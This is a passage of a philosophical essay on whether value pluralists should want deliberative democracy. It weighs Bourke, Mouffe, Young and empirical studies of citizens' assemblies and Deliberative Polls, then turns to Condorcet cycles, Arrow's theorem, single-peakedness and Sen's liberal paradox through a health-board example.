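Knops (2017), in *Validity and scope as criteria for deliberative epistemic quality across pluralism*, suggests a way to track how much people have agreed on. An argument is valid if accepting its premises commits people to its conclusion, or at least makes the conclusion more likely. Its scope is set by the assumptions that nobody in the discussion questioned. A group that records both will know why it reached its conclusion and which new objections would reopen the question.

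His example is the claim that people caring alone for children under school age should not have to look for work to receive benefits. An opponent says that sole carers should not be a burden on taxpayers. The first speaker persuades the opponent by replying that poor childcare leads to ill health and crime, which cost taxpayers more in the long run. Knops presents this as successful deliberation, and the two speakers do reach agreement. But their agreement concerns cost, and they no longer discuss the conflict between a child's need for a parent and the taxpayer's claim. If researchers later found that good nurseries saved the state money, the opponent would have no reason left to support the carers. Recording the scope would at least show how much depended on the assumption about cost.

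Knops also accepts a clearer understanding of a disagreement as a worthwhile result. He imagines two religions, both based on revelation, whose followers have tried for years to convert each other. Their failure shows that they share no premises from which either could persuade the other, but also that both have an interest in being free to practise their faith. They might then agree on freedom of conscience. For that, they also need to agree that neither should win by force, because the failure alone would not stop the larger religion from using it.

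### Who else could find the conflicts

Bourke's healthcare example casts some doubt on whether pluralists need public forums. He compiled his list of considerations himself, mostly from books and articles rather than from a forum, and it is a good list. He admits that it is incomplete. At a forum, a woman who had left her job to nurse her father might have pointed out that it omits unpaid carers, but a researcher could also have learned this by interviewing her.

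Experts may still overlook what their methods are not designed to detect. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe people near sources of toxic pollution who report illnesses that epidemiological studies usually fail to confirm. The residents may be mistaken, but these studies set demanding statistical standards and may miss a real increase in disease in a village of three hundred people. If the residents and the scientists can question each other, they may agree on precautions that neither would have proposed alone.

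Knops offers a more general reason not to leave the work to experts. People often discover their own assumptions only when somebody who doesn't share them objects, so they cannot list them in advance. An interviewer asks the questions she has thought of, while a resident at an open meeting can tell her that she is asking the wrong ones. Bourke does let experts advise citizens, but not decide for them. To take this role, experts must have a record of reliability, explain themselves plainly, answer to citizens and deliberate among themselves first.

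A free press can reach people whom a meeting would miss. Quarry workers who fear their employer may talk to a reporter anonymously, but they are unlikely to stand up in the town hall. Bourke accepts that public discussion of this kind can help people recognise conflicts, and objects only that it leaves many of them passive. Forums have the same problem on a smaller scale. A citizens' jury of twelve in a town of twenty thousand leaves nearly everyone to read about it in the paper. If engagement is the reason for having forums, their value depends heavily on how many people take part.

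The strongest alternative to democratic deliberation is a decision by a careful official. Suppose a planning inspector spends three months on the quarry. She walks the hill with the worshippers, visits families without work, invites objections to her draft and weighs everything she has heard. She may well reach a better decision than nine councillors could in an evening. The philosopher Cristina Lafont points out that "deliberative" and "democratic" are different properties, so a defender of deliberative democracy has to show separately why deliberation must be democratic. Bourke's argument that more voices reveal more conflicts gives the inspector a reason to consult widely, but it does not show that the people she consults should make the decision.

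Richardson's point about ends helps fill this gap. The inspector has to decide what respect for the hill requires. If she decides a fence around the summit is enough, the worshippers need some way to overrule her or at least make her answer them. The council could require her to defend her report at a public meeting before it votes. That would give the worshippers a real chance to change the decision, although one official would still have done most of the work behind it.

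She still could not achieve what Bourke most wants, which is for citizens themselves to understand the conflict. If her report goes straight to the councillors, the district may get an excellent decision while most residents understand the conflict no better than before. Bourke would count this as a failure, but someone who mainly wants good decisions would call it a success, and would need convincing that the residents' understanding is worth the evenings they would give up to gain it.

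## Whether deliberation should supplement or replace the liberal model

If the district thinks the understanding gained is worth the time, it might invite fifty residents to spend a month discussing the quarry. It would then have to decide how much authority their conclusion would have. It could make the conclusion binding on the council, forbid the council to vote until the residents have reported, or publish their report and leave the councillors free to ignore it.

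People who say that democracy should be deliberative may mean one of three things, and an argument for one may give little support to the others. *Replacement* is the claim that laws draw their authority from an exchange of reasons instead of from votes and rights. *Requirement* is the claim that votes have authority only if such an exchange comes first. *Addition* is the claim that elections and courts work better with some organised deliberation alongside them.

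In *The Problem of Value Pluralism* (2020), Crowder asks whether pluralists should insist on deliberation as well as votes and liberal rights, and concludes that deliberation should supplement the liberal model rather than replace it. Dimova-Cookson (2021), reviewing the book, says Crowder recommends a liberal form of Bellamy's deliberative democracy. Crowder's conclusion excludes replacement, but a supplement could be either a requirement or an addition, so it remains unclear how much deliberation pluralists should want.

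Few deliberative democrats defend replacing the liberal model outright. Even Cohen expects citizens to vote when they cannot agree. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further and would replace elected legislatures with assemblies of citizens picked by lottery, each making law in one area of policy.

### Talk without votes

Peter Levine, an American scholar of civic life, has spent three decades helping to run organisations that promote public deliberation, but he objects to making it the centre of political theory. In *why the deliberative democracy framework doesn’t quite work for me*, he lists other things he values, including personal liberties, nature and equanimity. He agrees with deliberative democrats that he should discuss these values with other people, but denies that the norms of discussion therefore outrank all other norms.

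Pluralists have a particular reason to agree with him. If no value comes first in every case, then reasoning together doesn't either, and the priority problem is as serious for replacing the liberal model with deliberation as it is for liberalism. Levine adds that some groups wisely keep very divisive topics off their agenda.

Levine's argument about market prices is weaker. He says that a people who governed through discussion alone would decide badly because they would have no prices to guide them. But citizens who deliberate can agree to leave the price of bread to the market, as legislatures usually do.

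He is more persuasive about power. Authoritarian governments sometimes organise deliberative forums too, and in China these help the Communist Party manage problems that might otherwise undermine its authority. Such a forum could discuss the quarry well, with both worshippers and labourers speaking and officials taking their advice. But if the officials stopped inviting the worshippers the following year, the worshippers could not vote them out or challenge them in court.

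Guerrero's assemblies would have real power, so this objection does not apply to them directly. He can also argue that members who never face an election owe nothing to campaign donors. But the lack of elections also makes it hard for the losing side to challenge a decision, because they could not campaign for more seats and could only hope that the next lottery favored them.

### Mouffe's objection to consensus

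Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks the deliberative ideal is misleading. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus rests on power and excludes somebody, and that calling it rational makes the exclusion harder to see. Her alternative is agonism, in which political opponents treat each other as legitimate adversaries rather than enemies to destroy. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean.

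The residents' forum illustrates her worry. Its fifty members might agree unanimously to quarry the hill and fence off the summit. Their report would record the agreement but omit that several worshippers had refused to attend because they would not discuss which parts of a sacred hill to give up. The council could then tell anyone who protested that the community had already reached a consensus.

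Bourke replies that agonists give up on reasoning too soon. For example, somebody at the forum might notice that the company could take the same stone from a valley where nobody worships, an option that two sides in a simple contest could easily miss. And if politics is only a contest of wills, a worshipper can complain that she lost but not that the council judged badly.

This is a little unfair to Mouffe, since the adversaries in her account do argue about liberty and equality. But she compares accepting an adversary's position to a conversion, and doubts that reasons can settle such disputes. She may be right about people's deepest commitments, but her view is less plausible for a choice between two quarry sites, where people with very different commitments can often agree that one plan does more damage.

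Her objection is also strongest against theorists who aim at consensus, and Bourke does not aim at it. Pluralists can accept her warning about who sets the agenda and who stays away, and it gives them another reason not to replace the liberal model. People left out of a forum that makes the final decision have no other recourse, but if the forum only advises an elected council, they can still vote, sue and demonstrate.

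### Who speaks well

Deliberation may also favour people who are good at it. In the 1990s the American philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that its usual norms reward calm, general and orderly speech, which privileged people have had more chance to practise. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count too. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries showing that men and people with high-status jobs tended to talk more. She proposed a larger place for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument.

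Bourke's loose rules for forums allow stories and testimony, but they don't ensure that people will take the widow talking about her bus as seriously as the treasurer.

Deliberative Polls, in which trained moderators guide random samples of the public through a discussion, provide some reassuring evidence. *Deliberative Distortions* examines 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, from 21 such polls. It finds no routine or strong tendency for groups to become uniform, grow more extreme or let some members dominate. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary public meetings, where a company's lawyer may speak first and longest.

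*Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines what people say in these discussions. A language model coded 6,232 statements from an event with 617 participants in 116 groups. The support members expressed for a proposal strongly predicted how their group's opinion shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified what they said. The measure of justification included examples and anecdotes, so a story could score well, which fits Young's defense of storytelling in deliberation.

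New information did not strengthen the link. This is a difficulty for Bourke's argument that forums are needed because participants will hear considerations they had missed. He could reply that a new consideration may help people recognise a conflict without changing which option they prefer. The study does not test this, and its correlations do not show what caused the shifts.

Young's and Sanders's criticisms also give a good reason to keep the vote. A ballot from somebody who speaks badly, or never speaks, counts as much as a lawyer's. If a decision drew its authority from the discussion alone, inequalities in the discussion would carry over into the law.

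### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known recent experiment. In September 2019, 526 registered voters, a stratified random sample from across the United States, met in Dallas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in moderated groups of about thirteen, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in confidential questionnaires. They did not have to reach a group decision. A comparison group of 844 voters answered the same questions but did not join the discussions.

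Twenty-six of the proposals divided the parties sharply at the start. Most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion took opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party gave the most extreme answer. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant, including one on a proposal that both parties ended up supporting. The comparison group hardly changed.

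| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they apply to live in the US | 63% → 78% against | 79% → 40% for |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 89% → 95% for | 36% → 61% for |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 82% → 59% for | 63% → 71% against |
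| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | 62% → 21% for | 15% → 5% for |

The two sides also liked each other more. Democrats' warmth ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14.

The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of talking from that of the briefing papers, the experts or a weekend in friendly company. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who received only information changed their views little or not at all, so talking probably contributed.

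It is harder to tell how many of these changes involved conflicts of value. Colorado Politics (2026), drawing on a later book by Fishkin, reports that many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. During the discussions they heard evidence that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. A voter who changed her mind because of this evidence corrected a mistaken belief, but she may care about fairness to taxpayers as much as before.

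Other changes look more like what pluralists hope for. Stanford News (2021) reports that attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others personally. Only registered voters could take part, so the sample included no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about their undocumented relatives or acquaintances. A voter who supported the return rule out of respect for the law might realise that it would divide a family she had just heard about, a loss she could have missed even if she had all her statistics right.

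A rating from 0 to 10 does not distinguish between these two voters. Pluralists also have no general reason to think a more moderate rating is better. If two values have no common measure, two people who understand a conflict equally well might rate the same proposal 2 and 8. A more useful test for pluralism would be to ask participants, before and after deliberating, what the other side would lose if they got their own way.

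Some of the effects also faded. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, but add that participants' voting intentions still differed markedly from the comparison group's more than a year later. PolicyEd, an educational website, says that people eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civic life. This is a problem for replacing the liberal model, because if a law's authority comes from what people think after deliberating, somebody has to decide whether their opinions on the last day count for more than their opinions a year later.

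### When everyone already agrees

Discussion can also make people more extreme. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie gathered 63 citizens from two Colorado cities to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder met separately from groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. An earlier version, by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, also reports that opinions within each group became less diverse.

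Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that such results occur because people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and because they adjust their opinions to keep up with the people around them. A group in Boulder discussing civil unions would probably hear a lot about equality and very little about religious tradition. Its members might all argue from the same value, as the seven councillors who spoke for growth did.

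Sunstein (2000) had already noticed that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and thought this was because organisers give them materials with competing claims of fact and value. Deliberative Polls also mix people with different opinions and keep their final answers private. So the Colorado and Dallas results are compatible, and they suggest that the effect of deliberation depends on who takes part and what they hear.

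The Colorado study was small, and its organisers chose the two cities for their politics, so it is weak evidence of how often like-minded groups become more extreme. A more recent preprint, *Deliberation and Polarization*, provides contrary evidence. In a laboratory experiment, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Some groups were like-minded and others mixed, and some had to agree unanimously while others used the median choice. Discussion consistently moved the allocations towards standards of fairness.

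This experiment is closer to a pure conflict of value, because the participants had few facts to get wrong. But one side of the conflict was their own interest, and deciding how much to keep is different from deciding between other people's jobs and other people's holy places. The researchers could also compare the allocations with standards of fairness, whereas nobody has such a standard for the quarry.

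Pluralists should not avoid like-minded groups altogether. Levine quotes the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who defends separate forums where members of subordinate groups can develop their own account of their interests. The worshippers may need to meet alone before they can explain to strangers what the hill means. They might come back more united and less willing to compromise, but the council would at least learn what they thought. The danger is greater if either the worshippers or the quarry's supporters never have to talk to anyone outside their own group.

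### Six weekends in Austria and two days in Lisbon

Citizens' assemblies usually give people more time. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) studied an assembly that the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn set up to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million. It met for six weekends in 2024. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected residents, and an algorithm picked 50 members from those who volunteered, balancing the need for a representative group against giving volunteers an equal chance of selection.

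Disslbacher and colleagues compared 38 members with about 200 volunteers who did not get a place, and compared both groups with 1,002 people surveyed from the general population. This let them separate the effect of taking part from differences between volunteers and everyone else.

Members learned a good deal. Just over 40 per cent of them correctly estimated how much wealth the richest 1 per cent own, compared with about 15 per cent of the other volunteers. Taking part did not increase support for taxing wealth and inheritances, but members came to agree on how to tax them. Most chose a tax that exempts the first €1 million, with 87 per cent choosing it for wealth and 77 per cent for inheritances. Eight months later, members still knew more and agreed more with one another than the other volunteers did.

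Members of the assembly may have agreed on €1 million because they judged that it balanced equality against the security that savings give a family. It may also just have been the easiest number to agree on, since the assembly's website had already presented it and members discussed it repeatedly. Disslbacher and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and framing.

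The members also had less to disagree about than the public did. On a 0-to-1 index of support for the two taxes, volunteers who were not selected for the council averaged 0.93, and the general population averaged 0.76. The organisers had matched the council closely to the population on 35 characteristics, but people who disliked such taxes were less likely to volunteer. Mouffe could cite this as an example of a consensus that partly reflects the absence of people who disagree.

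The council faced a difficult conflict of values when it divided the €25 million, because its fields of work included housing, health and the environment. The study's six main outcomes do not cover that decision, so we don't know whether members came to better understand what each cause would lose.

*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* provides the most direct evidence so far on Bourke's claim. It uses the random selection of members for an assembly run by Lisbon's local government, which met for two full days. In both editions studied, participants learned more about the issue, thought it more important and felt that government was more responsive to people like them. But they were no better at recognising the challenges of collective decision-making. Understanding that such decisions are hard differs slightly from seeing what a particular decision sacrifices,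 but one would expect the two to go together. The result is therefore discouraging for Bourke's claim, although two days may be too short.

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, an advocacy group's summary of nearly 70 studies, says that assemblies reliably increase people's sense of political efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can understand and influence politics. But in the two experiments, only the belief that government would respond increased in Lisbon, and overall efficacy fell slightly in Austria. Disslbacher and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the Austrian assembly lacked ties to government. The comparison gives some support to forums that report to an elected body over forums that don't, though the two assemblies also differed in many other ways.

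### What to require before a vote

Requiring deliberation before a vote is attractive because a vote to remove the worshippers' hill seems defective if nobody has heard them, even if every councillor follows the rules. But a rule that votes count only after *good* deliberation would be unworkable. The losing side could nearly always say that the others had not listened, and a judge would have to assess the quality of a conversation. Opponents of any change could also keep asking for more discussion, which would favour existing law.

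A more limited rule avoids most of this. It could require the council to hold an open hearing and publish a reply to the main objections before making certain decisions. A court could check that the council had done so without judging how sincerely anyone had listened. The rule could exempt emergencies such as floods and be stricter for irreversible decisions. It could not make the seven councillors care about the hill, but they would have to explain publicly why they were willing to lose it.

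Requiring voters to deliberate would be much harder to justify, partly because deliberation takes so much time. Even at an event as long as the one in Dallas, participants had less than ten minutes for each proposal, or under a minute per person, if each of the five issues had a single ninety-minute session in small groups. A district could discuss a single quarry much more thoroughly, but it would not have time to do the same for every bus route and school closure.

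Most people also decline to take part. In Austria only about one in seven of those invited volunteered, although members received €1,200 a weekend and free childcare. In another Austrian experiment, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) found that people who accept a standard invitation to a citizens' assembly are not representative in how far they believe they control what happens to them (their locus of control). If only people who had deliberated could vote, the electorate would be unrepresentative in similar ways. A resident who works nights and has never been to a meeting would lose her vote, which is her one dependable way to influence the council.

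A small forum can instead report to everybody else before they vote. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion, a parliamentary committee considered its report, and voters decided by referendum in 2018. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that press and television coverage can carry a forum's arguments to people who were not there. There is some evidence that written reports also help. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* (2026) describes a field experiment by Leino, Jäske and Setälä in which people who read a citizens' jury's statement on Finnish forest policy learned more about the issue.

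Forums seem particularly useful when people disagree about what would work. Nesta, a British innovation charity, helped bring together 72 people to consider six reforms to the funding of political parties. When they got stuck on whether a reform was feasible, an example from another country could break the deadlock. Such an example would not have shown them how to balance a party's freedom to raise money against equal influence for poorer voters.

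The case for supplementing the liberal model with deliberation is good, as long as organisers mix people with different views and moderate the discussion. But most of the measured benefits are gains in knowledge and goodwill, and evidence that forums help people understand conflicts of value is still limited. This is enough to justify holding forums before important decisions, but not to let them make those decisions. In the quarry dispute, the council should have to wait for the residents' report and answer it in public. It should then vote, and the worshippers should keep their right to go to court.

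## Combining conflicting values in one decision

Before the council votes on the quarry, each councillor who cares about both jobs and the hill has to weigh those two values to form an opinion. The vote then combines nine opinions into one decision. Both steps combine several things into one, but they raise different problems. A fair vote counts each person once because people have equal standing, but few people think that every value should count equally in every decision.

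A health budget makes it easier to put numbers on the two steps. Suppose a regional health board can afford one new programme, either prevention (vaccination and screening) or urgent care (more emergency beds). The board wants to improve total health in the region and to help the people who are worst off.

### Weighing two values

One member of the board scores the programmes from 0 to 10 on each value, and adds an advertising campaign that somebody has suggested.

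| Programme | Total health | Help for the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 8 | 3 |
| Urgent care | 4 | 6 |
| Advertising campaign | 7 | 2 |

To get one score for each programme, she has to decide how much each value counts. Let *w* be the weight she puts on total health, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on help for the worst off. Prevention then scores 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*), which is 3 + 5*w*. Urgent care scores 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which is 6 − 2*w*. Prevention scores higher if *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43.

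A monist who cares only about total health sets *w* at 1 and chooses prevention. Pluralists doubt that any one weight is correct, but they can still reject some as unreasonable. Suppose the board could defend any weight from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3, urgent care scores higher, by 5.4 to 4.5, while at 0.6 prevention does, by 6 to 4.8. Neither programme scores higher across the whole range, so the board has no general reason to prefer either.

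It can still reject the advertising campaign, because prevention scores one point higher on each value and therefore one point higher overall, whatever the weight. Gray may be right that reasons can't settle the choice between prevention and urgent care, but they can still narrow the choice to those two.

The limits on the weights can also exclude options that no rival beats on every value. For example, a chain of walk-in clinics might score 5 on total health and 4 on help for the worst off, better than urgent care on one value and better than prevention on the other. But prevention beats the clinics overall at any weight above 0.25, and all the allowed weights are above that, so the board can drop the clinics too.

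These calculations assume that a point of total health is worth the same amount of help for the worst off, however badly off those people are. They also assume that the board can measure each value, though "help for the worst off" might mean relieving the worst pain or adding years to the shortest lives. The case against the advertising campaign depends least on these assumptions, because it requires only that prevention do better on each value separately.

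### A slightly better programme

Prevention and urgent care may not be equally good even if neither is better, so tossing a coin to choose between them may be a mistake. The reason is the small-improvement argument, which we applied earlier to a woman choosing between a job and her friends.

Urgent care scores much higher than the advertising campaign at a weight of 0.3, but the campaign scores higher at 0.6, by 5 to 4.8, so neither is better across the range. The two are not exactly equal either. If they were, anything better than the campaign would also be better than urgent care, but prevention, which is better than the campaign at every weight, is not better than urgent care at every weight.

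Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, rests her case for options being "on a par" partly on this argument. The range of weights shows that the argument's premises can all be true together, but not that real values behave this way. Someone who believes in a single correct weight could say that the range from 0.3 to 0.6 only reflects our ignorance of it. The board would face the same hard choice on either view. More reflection might find the correct weight if one exists, but otherwise the board would still have to choose without one, however long it reflected.

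### Three groups and no winner

Suppose every member of the board has settled on a ranking of three options, and the board has to combine the rankings. The options are urgent care (A), prevention (B) and a new proposal (C) to give each district an equal share of the money and let it decide what to buy. The members form three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
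|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever programme the board chose, two thirds of its members would therefore prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every voter ranks the options consistently.

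Such a cycle lets whoever sets the agenda choose the result without changing anyone's mind. If the chair starts with a vote between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a different voting rule would not remove the difficulty altogether. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking, and asked whether any of them could meet a few modest conditions. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, a review of what voting theory and deliberative theory can learn from each other, gives five:

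1. *Universal domain*: the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. *Collective rationality*: the result is a complete ranking without cycles.
3. *The Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: no one person always determines the result.

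Majority rule meets all five conditions when there are only two options, but Arrow proved that no rule meets them all when there are more than two.

The health board's cycle violates collective rationality. The board could avoid cycles by awarding two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, but that violates independence. Suppose three members of a committee of five rank the programmes ABC and the other two rank them BCA. B then gets seven points and A gets six. If the two members switch to BAC, A wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because the two members could make B win again by pretending to rank A last.

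The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that such results undermine the idea that elections reveal a "will of the people". List reports that this view has lost support, partly because cycles seem to be rare. High estimates of their frequency assume that voters are equally likely to hold every possible ranking. With three options, most slight departures from that assumption make the chance of a cycle shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. This is less reassuring for a small board, which can easily split into three equal factions.

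The theorem also helps explain why weighing values is difficult. Suppose we rank the programmes by each value and then look for a rule that combines the rankings. A "dictator" would be a value that overrides all the others in every case, and pluralists deny that there is one. A single fixed weight escapes the theorem because it uses scores, which contain more information than rankings. But choosing one weight means claiming to know how much of one value is worth a given amount of another, and incommensurability casts doubt on that. A board that accepts a range of weights instead gives up part of collective rationality, because its ranking is no longer complete. An individual can leave a ranking incomplete for some time, but the board has to spend its budget by the end of the year.

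### Putting the programmes on a line

Suppose that before voting again, the board spends a day discussing what divides its members. They come to see the choice as being about how closely money should follow medical need. Urgent care goes to people who are already very ill, prevention goes to people at risk, and equal shares take no account of need. Everyone now places the programmes on a line in the order A–B–C.

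Equal shares are still Group 3's first choice, but its members now prefer spreading the money widely through prevention to concentrating it on emergency beds. Their ranking changes from CAB to CBA. B then beats A with the support of Groups 2 and 3, and beats C with the support of Groups 1 and 2. The board has a clear winner, although no group has changed its first choice.

The board's preferences have become *single-peaked*, which means that the options can be put in one left-to-right order so that each member likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. A member whose favourite is in the middle may prefer either end to the other. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

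This solution relaxes universal domain. Majority rule satisfies Arrow's other four conditions as long as everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line, and nobody can gain by voting dishonestly. But a constitution cannot guarantee single-peaked preferences. Some deliberative democrats hope that discussion will produce them by leading people to a meta-consensus, an agreement on what they disagree about.

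### Nine polls and thirteen issues

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this hope with data from nine Deliberative Polls. Participants had ranked three to five options on thirteen issues, before and after deliberating. Most of the issues concerned electricity supply in Texas. The others concerned the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, and an airport and property tax sharing around New Haven, Connecticut.

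For each issue, the researchers found the ordering of the options along a line that fitted the most participants' rankings. The score is the share of participants whose rankings fitted that line, so a score of 1 means that everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. With three options and no ties, the score cannot fall below two thirds. The health board started at two thirds, and its discussion raised the score to 1.

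Across the thirteen issues, the score rose by 0.101 on average. The change depended heavily on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Number of issues | Average score before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The score rose most on tax sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803. The four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already had a natural order. The score fell from 0.828 to 0.776 on Australia's head of state, a subject of much national debate.

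List and colleagues also found that participants did not generally move towards the same first choice. Agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. In one of the Texas polls, 99 people ranked new wind or solar plants first before deliberating, and no other option had more than 16 supporters. Afterwards, 96 people ranked energy conservation first, 61 chose new fossil-fuel plants, 32 chose wind or solar, and 17 chose buying electricity from elsewhere. First choices became more varied, but the share of rankings that fitted one line rose from 0.389 to 0.519.

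Two further results suggest that discussion and learning contributed. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing, and each half's score on tax sharing rose mostly or entirely while it was discussing that subject. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, the average rise was 0.147 among participants who finished better informed and 0.052 among the rest. Even on the three high-attention issues, the score rose among the better informed, though it fell among the others. List and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people might have picked up ready-made rankings from politicians they trusted.

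On all thirteen issues in the polls, one option could beat or tie with every other both before and after the discussions, so the polls do not show deliberation ending a cycle. The winner changed on eight issues, so deliberation may have had more effect on which option won than on whether there was a winner. The evidence supports the more modest claim that discussion makes cycles less likely, at least when the subject is fairly new to people.

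Discussion among stubborn people might even make group preferences less coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) ran computer simulations in which deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences, rather than remove them, when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Simulations cannot show how common such people are, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a debate in which everybody has already taken sides.

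### What the line leaves out

Group 3's original ranking makes sense if its members cared mainly about local control. Equal shares (C) would let each district decide for itself, local hospitals would run the emergency beds (A), and the regional government would run the prevention programme (B). The group ranked the programmes in that order, from most local to most central. The day's discussion may have shown them that need mattered more than they had realised. Or the other groups may have talked about need all day, until local control dropped out of the debate. The rankings would look the same in both cases, but the second should worry a pluralist.

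Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that getting everyone to see a choice in the same way is much harder, and much less compatible with pluralism, than it sounds. The board members would have to mean the same thing by "need", but a surgeon might think of how ill people are and a social worker of how poor they are. They would also have to agree on where the money would go, because if prevention mainly reached poor districts, the social worker could put it at the end of the line, beyond urgent care. In politics, people fight over what such words mean, so agreement on one meaning may only show that one side has won.

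Ottonelli and Porello also object that a single line turns different values into opposites. Someone who wants equal shares because she believes in local control is not against meeting need, but the line places her at the opposite end from it. Once the group has adopted the line, anyone whose ranking does not fit it looks confused.

These objections are strong against the claim that discussion should give everyone the same picture of a choice. They are weaker against the claim that discussion helps prevent cycles, which requires much less. The polls measured only the pattern of people's rankings, and cycles become unlikely well before every ranking fits a common pattern. Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that majorities will not cycle if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. If nobody on the board thinks prevention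 is the worst programme, the board avoids a cycle even if its members mean different things by "need".

The winner on a line can also be an option at one end rather than a moderate compromise. Dryzek and Niemeyer arranged the options for the Bloomfield Track, the rainforest road, by how much vehicle access they allowed. Before the citizens' jury deliberated, the option that could beat all the others was stabilising the road's steep slopes, which was in the middle of the line. Afterwards it was closing the road, which was at one end, because most of the jurors had moved to that position.

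### Rights against a unanimous wish

Protecting rights can also produce a cycle, even without a majority vote. Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about two people, whom he called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel many people had considered obscene. The possible outcomes are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or neither does.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because it might broaden Prude's mind. Lewd's second choice is to read it himself, and his last is that nobody reads it.

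Now suppose that people have a right to decide what they read. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so society should rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody do so, so society should rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society should rank "Prude" above "Lewd", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that any rule that works for all preferences, respects unanimous wishes and guarantees at least two people a say over one personal choice each will sometimes produce such a cycle.

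If both men use their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse. They could sign a contract, but somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading. Sen concluded that a unanimous wish should not always prevail, since people may want things for others that are none of their business. The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights should not enter the social ranking at all. In his view, people exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the remaining options.

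Pluralists have their own reason to distrust unanimity here, because an outcome that every person prefers may still be worse on some value, such as liberty. The health board, by contrast, could reject the advertising campaign because prevention was better on every value. Discussion can remove the conflict if Prude comes to think that what Lewd reads is Lewd's own business. If Prude then likes "Lewd" and "nobody" equally, and still prefers both to reading the book himself, the unanimous wish disappears. But discussion can also give people more opinions about how their neighbours should live.

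### Agreed reasons, rejected conclusion

A further problem is especially awkward for Bourke and other deliberative democrats, who want groups to reason together as well as vote. Suppose a panel of three agrees to fund prevention if, and only if, two statements are true: prevention would save more lives than urgent care, and the number of lives saved should settle this budget. The members vote on each statement and on whether to fund prevention.

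| | Prevention would save more lives | Lives saved should settle this budget | Fund prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

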